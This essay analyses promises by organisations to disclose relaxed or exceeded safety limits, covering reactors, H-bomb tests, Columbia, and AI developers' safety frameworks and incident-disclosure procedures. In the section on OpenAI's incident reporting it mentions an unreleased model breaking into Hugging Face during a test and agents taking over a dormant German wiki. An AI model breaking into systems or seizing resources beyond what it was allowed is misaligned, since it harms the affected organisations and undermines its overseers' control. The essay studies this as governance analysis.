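# Promising in Advance to Disclose Exceeded Safety Limits in High-Risk Technologies

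## What it means to promise disclosure of an exceeded safety limit

Organisations that run dangerous technologies usually set limits on themselves. A reactor operator keeps pressures and temperatures within set bounds, a weapons programme caps the radiation dose its staff may take, and an AI developer commits not to release a model with certain abilities until protections are in place. Under pressure, organisations sometimes loosen these limits. In a disclosure promise, an organisation commits in advance to tell the public when it loosens or crosses a limit, or when something then goes wrong. Some AI developers have included such promises in their published safety rules, and operators of nuclear power plants have similar legal duties. People disagree about whether to believe these promises, because an organisation has to keep them when it least wants to.

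A safety limit is generally a stated boundary on risk, capability or operating conditions that an organisation says it will not cross without stronger safeguards. Nuclear engineering has an unusually exact definition. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* defines a reactor's safety limits as bounds on process variables, set to protect the physical barriers against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. An operator that exceeds one must shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and review and record the cause. It may not restart the reactor until the Commission agrees. An exceedance is any crossing of a safety limit, whether or not it is deliberate or causes harm. In a reactor, it usually means that an earlier defence has already failed, because automatic protective devices must act at a lower setting, chosen to correct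 the problem before the reactor reaches the limit. The limits are part of the operating licence, so changing one requires amending the licence.

### Why organisations relax their limits

Most organisations outside nuclear power have more freedom than that. A relaxation is a deliberate decision to raise a safety limit or lower the safeguards it requires, usually because the limit has got in the way of something the organisation badly wants.

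Military urgency is one such reason. In 1954 the United States tested hydrogen bombs in the Pacific during Operation Castle, with a general ceiling of 3,900 milliroentgens on each person's radiation exposure. Joint Task Force Seven, the command in charge of the tests, raised that ceiling for a list of named people in its *Special Orders Number 87*, on the ground that some missions were essential and required a departure from occupational safety standards. Urgency can also lead a plant to operate with a thin safety margin from the start. The National Academies trace most of the releases of radioactive iodine-131 from Hanford, the American plutonium works, to the years 1944 to 1947, when the hurry for plutonium led the plant to process reactor fuel after only a few days of cooling. The plant later let the fuel cool for about six months.

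Production pressure weakens safety limits less visibly. According to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, the space shuttle's external fuel tank was supposed to shed no foam or debris, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) states that one part of the tank lost foam on 10 percent of the flights with visible evidence. A few months before foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia, another flight took a significant strike. The Board found that the goal of finishing a space station module on time encouraged managers to keep flying. On this account, nobody rewrote the requirement; people got used to breaking it, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance. A promise to announce a relaxed limit depends on someone deciding to relax it, and gradual drift may never involve such a decision.

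In AI development, the pressure to lower safeguards comes largely from rivals. Some developers have planned for this with a competitor clause, which lets them lower their safeguards if a rival has a comparable model with weaker ones.

### Three promises that are easy to confuse

An organisation can promise to announce when it relaxes a safety limit, when a limit is exceeded, or when an incident occurs under a relaxed limit. An incident is an event that causes harm or unauthorised effects, or comes close to doing so. The same case can require disclosure under one of these promises but not another, though people tend to speak of all three as one promise to "be transparent".

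Suppose a chemical plant keeps a vessel below 100 degrees. On Monday the plant is behind on its orders and management raises the limit to 110. On Wednesday the thermometer reads 105. On Friday it reads 112, and escaping steam burns a worker.

| Event | Promise to announce a relaxation | Promise to announce an exceedance | Promise to announce an incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday: limit raised from 100 to 110 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
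| Wednesday: reading of 105 | Not covered | Covered only if the old limit still counts | Not covered |
| Friday: reading of 112 | Not covered | Covered | Covered only if a close call counts |
| Friday: steam burns a worker | Not covered | Not covered, though the reading is | Covered |

If the plant has promised to announce only relaxations, it must make a statement on Monday but can stay silent about the burned worker without breaking its promise. If it has promised to announce only exceedances, the promise must also specify which limit counts. Wednesday's reading of 105 exceeds the limit the neighbours know about but complies with the one now in force. Without that detail, the plant's unannounced decision on Monday means it no longer has to report the reading.

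A limit can also be raised after it has been exceeded. The Los Angeles Times' *New Concerns Raised on 1954 H-Bomb Tests* describes a declassified memo which suggests that the government approved high radiation doses for the Pacific tests after they had happened. Similarly, if a plant exceeds its limit with a reading of 105 on Wednesday, then on Thursday raises the limit above 105 and backdates the change to Monday, it has no exceedance to disclose under the new limit.

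The incident promise also has a gap. At 112 degrees the plant was above even the relaxed limit, so a lawyer could argue that the burn did not happen "under" that limit. Wording such as "while the relaxed limit is in force" would close the gap.

Of the three, only the announcement of a relaxation can reach people before anything has gone wrong, while neighbours, employees or legislators can still object. But outsiders have little chance of noticing a relaxation themselves, because it is a decision made on paper, whereas a worker's burns are seen by the hospital and the family. So the promise that would be most useful to the public is probably also the easiest to break unnoticed.

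### The parts of a disclosure promise

Suppose the plant promises to tell the public within seven days if the temperature passes the limit. This promise includes a trigger (the condition that obliges the organisation to disclose), an audience and a deadline. It omits who decides whether the trigger has been met, what happens if the plant stays silent, and whether the plant may change the promise.

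The promise should specify who decides whether the limit was exceeded, as well as the limit itself. If the plant manager may rule that the thermometer was faulty, the promise depends on the manager's willingness to rule against the plant. Schelling (1956), discussing threats in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a commitment should leave as little room as possible for judgement, because when the time comes to act, everyone involved may prefer to find that the condition was not met. In his example from 1950, the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid announced larger allotments for countries with sound policies and smaller ones for the rest. The plan was not believable because the agency had never set the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. The plant's promise has the same weakness if the public never learned that the limit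 was 100.

The promised disclosure may go to the public or to a narrower audience. A report to a regulator, a government or an affected party is a notification, and it may never become public. The reactor rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires this kind of report. For AI, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists information that companies could give the public or trusted partners before training a large new model, including whether they expect its capability to approach a risk threshold. The choice of audience affects how firmly the promise binds. Schelling observed that a commitment to a single third party can dissolve if that party agrees to release the person who made it, whereas commitments to many people are hard to renegotiate. For example, a plant can ask one official to waive a promise more easily than it can ask a whole town.

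A deadline for disclosure needs a starting point as well as a length. If a company promises to disclose within seven days, and the seven days begin only once management is satisfied that a reading above the limit was genuine, rather than when the reading was taken, disclosure could be delayed for months. The penalty for breaking the promise may be a fine, a lost licence, a lawsuit or only a damaged reputation.

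Organisations have decent reasons to want the right to amend their promises, since limits set with limited knowledge may turn out to be wrong. But if a plant can withdraw its promise without telling anyone, it can then stay silent about an exceeded limit without breaking the promise. A right to amend weakens the promise less if the plant must announce any amendment some weeks before it takes effect.

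### Why an honest promise may still fail

Careful drafting matters mainly because organisations may later not want to keep their word. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), written for the award to the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a government that pledges a tax cut to attract investment. Once the factories are built, the government can withdraw the cut and collect the revenue. A central bank that announces low inflation faces a similar temptation after employers and workers have settled wages based on the announcement. Policymakers can face this temptation even if they promised in good faith and their goals never change, because people have already acted on the promise.

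The chemical plant gains something when it makes the promise, perhaps the town's consent to build or easier recruitment. By the Friday of the burn, it already has those gains, and any harm from disclosure is still to come. If the townspeople can foresee this, they will trust the promise less from the start, and even a plant that fully intends to be honest will have trouble showing it.

The standard remedy is credible commitment, in which the promiser arranges beforehand either to want to keep the promise later or to have no choice. Reiter, a political scientist, describes tying one's hands as making it impossible to renege, or ensuring that one would lose too much by reneging. Schelling's example is a corporation's "right" to be sued. This right benefits the corporation, because a firm that nobody could sue would have no way to make its promises believable and would find it hard to borrow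 or sign a contract.

Reputation can serve the same purpose where law is absent, but Schelling noted that pledging it works only if others can see both the commitment and the outcome. With most promises, such as to deliver goods or repay a loan, the other side eventually sees the outcome. But it may never see an exceeded limit that an organisation promised to disclose, because the organisation can break that promise by doing nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish a plant with nothing to report from one that is hiding a reading above the limit.

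Schelling also suggested partly getting round the difficulty by tying the bargain to something observable, even if the parties really care about something else. The plant could publish its temperature record on the first of every month, so that a missing record would itself be a visible breach. This helps only as far as people trust the record. In economic policy, according to the Nobel Prize organisation, research after Kydland and Prescott moved from rigid rules, which leave too little room for unexpected events, towards institutions such as independent central banks. The plant's equivalent would be to let an outside inspector read the thermometer.

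### Thresholds and safeguards in AI development

In AI, a safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes many of the actions in these frameworks as if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated level of ability (a capability threshold), the developer will apply stated protections (safeguards). Safeguards include security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), controls on who may use the model and for what, and monitoring of its use.

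In late 2025, Anthropic's framework set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's framework had two tiers: a model at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needed them even during development. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine of the frameworks used capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provided for their own revision.

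The temperature example also applies here, with two adjustments. First, developers expect their models to grow more capable, so passing a threshold is not in itself a failure. The limit pairs a threshold with required safeguards, and a developer exceeds it by going ahead with a model that is past the threshold while those safeguards are missing. Second, a developer can relax the limit either by raising the threshold or by requiring weaker safeguards.

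AI developers also have no instrument that directly measures whether a model has exceeded a safety limit. Bengio and colleagues note that developers' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and that no standardised external audits exist. In 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. This was cautious, but it also shows how much the trigger depends on the developer's own judgement. The law has begun to make parts of the arrangement mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

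### Three views of the promise

Some people think that promising disclosure in advance can bind an organisation. The promise gives employees, journalists and courts a definite commitment to hold the organisation to, and makes later silence riskier for it. Others think the promise fails when it is needed, because the events most worth announcing are also the most damaging to announce, and the organisation usually controls the evidence. A third group doubts that the public should hear first. They would send reports to a regulator or another authority, which can demand the technical detail, act on it, and withhold facts that an attacker could use.

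The first two views disagree largely about whether outsiders can tell when an organisation has stayed silent about an exceeded limit, which will differ between a reactor, a weapons plant and an AI laboratory. They also disagree about whether silence harms the organisation more than disclosure does. That depends on the exposure probability (the chance that a hidden event will become known anyway) and the concealment penalty (the extra harm to an organisation if it is found to have hidden the event). The third view raises a separate question, whether the public is the right audience. Someone could answer no and still believe that organisations keep every promise they make.

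## What AI developers have promised to announce

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised, more than once, to make announcements about their safety limits. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to tell the public if it relaxed its requirements because of a rival, and in September 2026 it set itself deadlines for making incidents public. Anthropic used to promise a statement about risk if a rival's conduct led it to lower its safeguards. Since February 2026 it has relied instead on regular reports, which generally include any departures from its policy. Although the promises differ in most other respects, all are voluntary, and neither company has set a penalty for breaking them.

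| Promise | Trigger | Who decides | Audience | Deadline | Right to amend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025: acknowledge an adjustment | OpenAI adjusts its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | The public | Apparently before the change; no number of days | OpenAI expects to keep updating the framework |
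| Anthropic, May 2025: acknowledge the overall risk | Anthropic lowers its safeguards because a rival lacks equivalent ones | Anthropic | Unspecified | None | Anthropic replaced the promise in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, 2026: report deviations | Anthropic departs from its own policy | Anthropic | The public | Generally the next Risk Report, up to about seven months later | Anthropic promises to log every change |
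| OpenAI, September 2026: report misbehaving models | OpenAI judges that a case warrants disclosure | Safety and alignment teams, then senior leadership if an employee objects | The public | Six or twelve business days; none for larger investigations | OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria |
| OpenAI, October 2026: alert those affected | OpenAI is confident that an incident has occurred | OpenAI | Affected agencies and organisations | "Immediately", with no fixed period | OpenAI is waiting for governments to set a period |

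### OpenAI's promise to acknowledge a lowered safeguard

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's rulebook for models that could cause severe harm. Under the second version, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it checks rigorously that the risks have really changed, tells the public about the adjustment, satisfies itself that severe harm would not become meaningfully more likely overall, and keeps its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, add that OpenAI would share information to support its claim that its safeguards are more protective.

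The acknowledgement is among the things OpenAI said it "would first" do, so the public would apparently hear of a relaxation before it took effect. But OpenAI did not say how far in advance, and a statement on the morning of a model's release would seem to be enough. It also did not say how much detail the statement must contain. OpenAI could acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements on cyberattacks without naming the safeguard it had dropped, although its promise to share supporting information would push it to say more.

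The promise applies only when OpenAI relaxes a requirement in response to a rival. OpenAI calls the framework a living document that it expects to keep updating, so it can also lower a requirement by publishing a new version. The April 2025 update did something similar when it moved the risk of AI-driven persuasion out of the framework, leaving OpenAI to deal with it through other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning. OpenAI announced that change, though the competitor clause did not require it to. Outsiders can spot a limit relaxed in a public document by comparing versions, but they can't use this method to detect a company quietly departing from a document it has left unchanged.

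OpenAI is rewriting the framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI no longer thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI came to this view because one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face during a test, and because it had concluded that its next major model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyber capability.

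OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version by early November 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it still judged Astra under the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. Its news page, *Safety*, lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The acknowledgement clause therefore presumably still stands. OpenAI has not promised to keep it in the rewrite, and its removal would be easy to miss among many other changes.

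In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks. It states that the two documents overlap, but that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and includes practices that go beyond the law. It is therefore unclear whether the promise to acknowledge an adjustment has any legal force.

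### Anthropic's move to periodic reports

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a very narrow competitor clause (Anthropic, 2023). As Williams and colleagues recount, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments.

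The October 2024 version widened the clause considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that lowering them would then add little risk, and said it would argue for American regulation to reduce the total risk to an acceptable level.

The clause remained in version 2.2, of May 2025, under which Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk if it lowered its safeguards for this reason. This promise is weaker than OpenAI's because Anthropic could have kept it by stating that AI systems had become dangerous, without mentioning that it had just dropped a safeguard. Many listeners would probably have asked why the company was making the statement, but Anthropic had not promised to explain.

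Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Under this and later versions, up to 3.4 in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and generally reports deviations from the policy in the next one. The policy also permits, but does not require, Anthropic to give public notice of substantiated noncompliance.

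The new promise is broader than the old one in one respect, because it also covers deviations that have nothing to do with a rival. Its weakness is that disclosure can be slow. Each Risk Report covers events up to a certain date, which Anthropic can set 30 days before publication. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 July that covers events up to 1 June, and the company departs from its policy on 2 June. The July report would leave this out, and the next one might not appear until 1 January, about seven months after the deviation.

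If Anthropic published every three months instead, the longest wait would be about four months. A deviation just before a coverage date would become public in about 30 days. The word "generally" allows exceptions, so the wait could exceed seven months if Anthropic departs from its usual practice. The length of the wait matters in AI because a developer may release several models in that time. Anthropic released four versions of the policy itself between late February and late May 2026.

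Some of those versions may make the reports more reliable or more timely. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it can approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects. In May the company refined its rules for updates between reports when a model's risks change. A deviation from the policy would not necessarily prompt such an update, because it need not change a model's risks. Anthropic has also expanded employees' channels for reporting noncompliance and let them make informal inquiries about possible violations. These channels give the company a better chance of learning about a deviation, but they are internal.

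Anthropic has made a firmer commitment about changes to the policy itself. It promises to log all of them, both on a public web page and in the policy document. The page includes relaxations, such as the narrowing of a security standard in May 2025. The standard had previously excluded only sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it had to protect against, but the change excluded sophisticated insiders in general.

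In October 2024, Anthropic announced that it had exceeded a limit in its policy and was relaxing that limit. Reviewing its first year under the policy, the company disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days after the required three-month interval ended. It extended the interval to six months, saying that rushed testing gave worse results. This and the company's other lapses were easy to admit. Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay.

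Anthropic has also had trouble judging whether a trigger has been met. Its earlier policy required a written case about the risks of misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) once a model could do certain kinds of AI research. By February 2026 Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but it acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore committed, when it launched the previous model, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Outsiders can check this trigger more easily, since they can see that a new model has come out and judge for themselves how capable it is.

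### Developers that measure themselves against rivals

AI developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a baseline, such as a world in which the model does not exist. Under a competitor clause, the baseline is rivals' models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 used this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. The six are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In the brief's summaries of their frameworks, only OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment publicly.

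In February 2025, Google DeepMind made its whole framework conditional, writing that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt ...". It removed this line in September 2025, but it may still adjust the security of a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon assess a model partly by comparing it with what else is available. For Meta, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a given attack could not happen without "this particular model". Microsoft considers how much a model helps compared with other available tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon looks for a material "uplift" beyond existing tools and public research, which might include other models. A rival's release can therefore reduce a developer's obligations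 to the public. Suppose Meta has a model that gives unique help with some attack, and a month later a rival releases one that helps just as much. Meta's model is arguably no longer critical, although it has not changed. Even a strict promise to announce relaxations might not cover this case, because Meta would not have decided to relax anything.

The argument for competitor clauses is sensible. If an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already available, an attacker can use that one, so strict safeguards on other models may achieve little. Safeguards also take time and money. Williams and colleagues accept the intuition but doubt that a developer can tell when it applies.

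To use the clause properly, a developer must establish that the rival's model has passed the relevant threshold. This is hard even with its own models, as Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 showed. With a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on press releases and technical reports, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

The developer must also show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders who test a model's behaviour may not discover everything its maker did before release. Two companies can also use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that developers appear to have no rigorous way to measure how well even their own safeguards work. If a developer overestimates the rival's model or underestimates its safeguards, it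 may wrongly conclude that it can lower its own. Developers have sometimes evaluated each other's models, which could reduce such errors.

Even a correct comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. Some harms grow with the number of users, such as harm from bad medical advice, so a second careless developer adds to the damage done by the first. Someone might also combine two models with slightly different strengths to do more harm than either could alone. And if several developers have competitor clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their safeguards at once. Or each could repeatedly accept slightly more risk than the others had just accepted, until the total increase was large. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

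These difficulties make OpenAI's promise of a public acknowledgement more valuable, because a rival can't correct a judgement that a developer makes about it in private. If OpenAI said publicly that it was lowering a safeguard because a particular rival had none, the rival would have good reason to correct any mistake and the information to do so.

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. This is some evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, since it promised to announce it if it did. It is very little evidence about Google DeepMind, which has not promised an announcement and so could adjust its safeguards quietly without breaking a promise.

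### OpenAI's deadlines for publishing incidents

Until September 2026, OpenAI had no regular procedure for telling the public when its models misbehaved. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company describing its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI had often waited to report several cases together or had added them to the documentation of a new model.

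The change followed a case that OpenAI had not disclosed. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that OpenAI officials had known. The company replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) covered its promise of a new procedure on 5 September. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports on individual cases.

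The procedure covers misalignment, which OpenAI defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It is therefore a promise about incidents and does not oblige OpenAI to announce that it has relaxed a limit. It would presumably cover the German wiki, since a case no longer has to be a security breach to qualify. OpenAI's staff decide which cases warrant disclosure, and the company need not publish every odd output.

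Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then look at what happened, what remains unknown and whether anyone outside the company was affected. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for these cases. OpenAI publishes a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, which generally involve third parties, take longer, and according to Gulf News OpenAI set no fixed timetable for them.

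Gulf News also reports that OpenAI "aims" to meet the two deadlines, while Fried and Sabin report that it will meet them. This small difference matters because a company that misses a deadline it only aimed to meet has not clearly broken a promise.

Neither account gives the starting point for the deadline. The count could start when the model misbehaves, when an employee flags the case or when the safety team assigns it to a track. The last seems the most natural reading, since the length of the deadline depends on the track. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 March, an employee flags it on 1 May, and the team decides on 1 June that the case is ready for disclosure. OpenAI would have to publish by about 10 May if the count starts with the flag, but would have until about 10 June, more than three months after the event, if it starts with the team's decision. In that case, the team could also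 keep the deadline from starting by not assigning the case to a track.

Neither deadline applies to the most serious cases, which go on a track for large investigations. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on that track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). Fried and Sabin note that the company has described the breach as its most severe event of this kind.

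There are legitimate reasons for this. When a model has broken into someone else's systems, the victim may need time to repair them before the details become public, and finding out what the model did can take a long investigation. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it does not promise to, and it allows security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations to delay the details. A firm deadline for a short initial notice, with the details to follow, would meet most of these concerns.

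OpenAI makes the whole disclosure decision internally. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged case needs further investigation. An employee who disagrees with the reviewers' decision not to disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin. Those leaders are also responsible for the company's reputation. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

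Outsiders would also struggle to notice a missed deadline. According to ITPro, a published report includes what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the problem. To check whether OpenAI met the six-day deadline, a reader would need to know when the count began. Outsiders cannot check cases that OpenAI never publishes, and CNA reported that the company cautioned that its first six cases were not a comprehensive account of those it knew about.

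OpenAI's later safety documents still cover disclosure. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, has a section headed "Incident Response and Disclosure", alongside sections on containing, testing and monitoring models.

In October OpenAI separately promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made the promise without committing to a number of days. He said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore's government would set one. The promise does not limit how long OpenAI can take to become confident. Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear anything, while others want to know as soon as OpenAI does.

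Such an alert may never lead to an announcement that names the victim, because OpenAI lets the affected organisation choose whether to be named in cases found in its review of past activity. If the organisation declines, The Straits Times reports, OpenAI publishes a general account of what it found and how it responded.

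## The case that a promise made in advance can hold

The hopeful view is that an organisation can gain by giving up some of its own freedom, and that a public promise is one way to do so. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic may have reason to keep their promises even though neither has attached a penalty to them.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling treated the ability to bind oneself as a kind of power. He imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his captive, but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling's solution is for the captive to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then let him go, knowing he can reveal the secret if the captive talks. An organisation can make a promise of disclosure credible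 in the same way, by giving others a means to penalise it if it stays silent.

A promise to disclose is easier to make before a limit has been exceeded. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, argued that people who disagree about AI can still support a commitment to add safeguards once a model becomes dangerous. People who expect such a model soon can expect the safeguards soon too, and people who never expect one give up little beyond the cost of some testing. Similarly, a plant manager who is sure that a vessel will stay below its limit of 100 degrees loses almost nothing by promising to announce a higher reading, but would probably refuse to make that promise after a reading of 112.

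Karnofsky also pointed out that some AI companies' policies bring the board or the wider staff into important decisions, so that more people might notice a breach. He did not think this was enough. In his view, voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and the approach would eventually need outside auditors and regulation. (Karnofsky disclosed in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president and so has a financial interest in the company.)

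Developers give similar reasons for publishing their frameworks. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would act as an "internal forcing function", leading its staff to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. In February 2026, the company judged that this had worked. To meet its own standard, it had built filters against content useful for chemical and biological weapons. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. This is Anthropic's assessment of itself, and some of these changes might have happened without the policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) likewise says that the company uses outside assessors because they help to validate its safety claims, find its blind spots and build trust.

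Anthropic's record also includes a case that is awkward for this view. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the 2026 rewrite, says Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first. Many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that all AI developers' safety commitments were worthless.

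A defender of promises can reply that the promise worked as it should, because Anthropic made the change openly and lost trust for it. That loss was evidently not enough to stop the company. But an AI developer could lose its place in the market by pausing development, and it usually loses much less by announcing a lapse. So a developer that abandons a promise to pause might still keep a promise to disclose.

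### When announcing costs less than silence

A simple comparison shows how a promise might change an organisation's decision. Let D be the cost of announcing an event, q the exposure probability and P the concealment penalty. An organisation that announces the event pays D for certain. One that stays silent pays nothing if the event remains secret, but pays D + P if it comes out. Silence therefore costs q(D + P) on average, and announcing is cheaper when

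q > D / (D + P).

Suppose an announcement would cost the chemical plant $100,000. If the penalty for concealment is $50,000, announcing is cheaper only if q, the chance of exposure, exceeds 100/150, or about 0.67. If the penalty is $400,000, q need only exceed 100/500, or 0.20. With a 30 percent chance of exposure, silence costs an average of $45,000 under the small penalty and $150,000 under the large one. The plant would therefore save money by hiding the reading in the first case and by announcing it in the second.

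A promise works by raising P, because a hidden event is then also a broken promise. Neighbours who might have forgiven a plant's operator for not reporting one reading may be less forgiving if the operator had promised to report it. They may also start to doubt the operator's other assurances. This risk should matter a good deal to AI developers, who regularly ask customers and governments to trust tests they ran on their own models. A promise may also raise q slightly, since an employee who has read it knows that silence is a breach and not just a management decision.

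The comparison assumes that the event does the same damage whether the organisation announces it or someone else reveals it. It also assumes that managers care about average costs, including costs that might arrive after they have left. Even on these assumptions, the penalty has to be very large when exposure is unlikely. With D at 100, P must exceed 100 if q is 0.5, but 1,900 if q is 0.05. People who want promises to bind therefore have good reason to try to raise q too.

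### How silence can give an organisation away

So far, outsiders have learned nothing from silence. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who know more than buyers about a product's quality. They showed that buyers can sometimes infer almost everything from a seller's silence, a result economists call unravelling.

Suppose the plant's highest reading this month was 90, 95, 100, 105 or 110 degrees, each equally likely. The plant knows the figure and can publish proof of it. The townspeople know only the five possibilities, and the plant wants them to believe that the reading was low. If they expected the plant to stay silent whatever the reading, they would assume the average, 100. But a plant with a reading of 90 or 95 would then look better by publishing, so the townspeople should expect it to publish. The same reasoning then applies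 to the remaining readings.

| Step | Readings that silence might conceal | What the town assumes on average | Readings the plant would rather publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 | 100 | 90, 95 |
| 2 | 100, 105, 110 | 105 | 100 |
| 3 | 105, 110 | 107.5 | 105 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | None |

These steps happen in people's reasoning, not over several months. At the end, only a plant with the worst reading has no reason to publish, and it gains nothing by staying silent because the townspeople already assume its reading is 110.

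The argument depends on several assumptions. The plant must have the reading, and the townspeople must know that it does. The plant must be able to prove the true figure and unable to fake a better one, and publishing must have no drawback for the plant beyond what people learn from it. Everyone must also agree that lower readings are better, and the townspeople must be sceptical enough to follow the reasoning through. If any of these fails, a plant with a bad reading may be able to stay silent without revealing that the reading is bad.

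Unravelling does not require a promise, but a well-designed promise can help create the conditions for it. If the plant promises to publish each month's highest reading, for example, the townspeople know that it has a figure and can treat a missing one as bad news. Anthropic's scheduled Risk Reports have some of this advantage, because readers would notice a missing report, although they might not notice an omission from a published one.

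### Regular statements and outside records

An organisation can go further and have an executive sign a statement every month that no incident occurred. To hide an incident, the executive must then lie in writing. This mainly raises P, because someone who said nothing can plead an oversight more easily than someone who signed a false statement. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American law has similarly required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports personally. Regular statements may also raise q a little, because a careful executive will ask colleagues before signing.

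Schelling suggested that two parties who distrust each other can divide a large bargain into small steps, so that each can test the other while risking little. Monthly statements work in a similar way. If a plant admits two small exceedances in thirty months, the town has some reason to believe the other twenty-eight statements.

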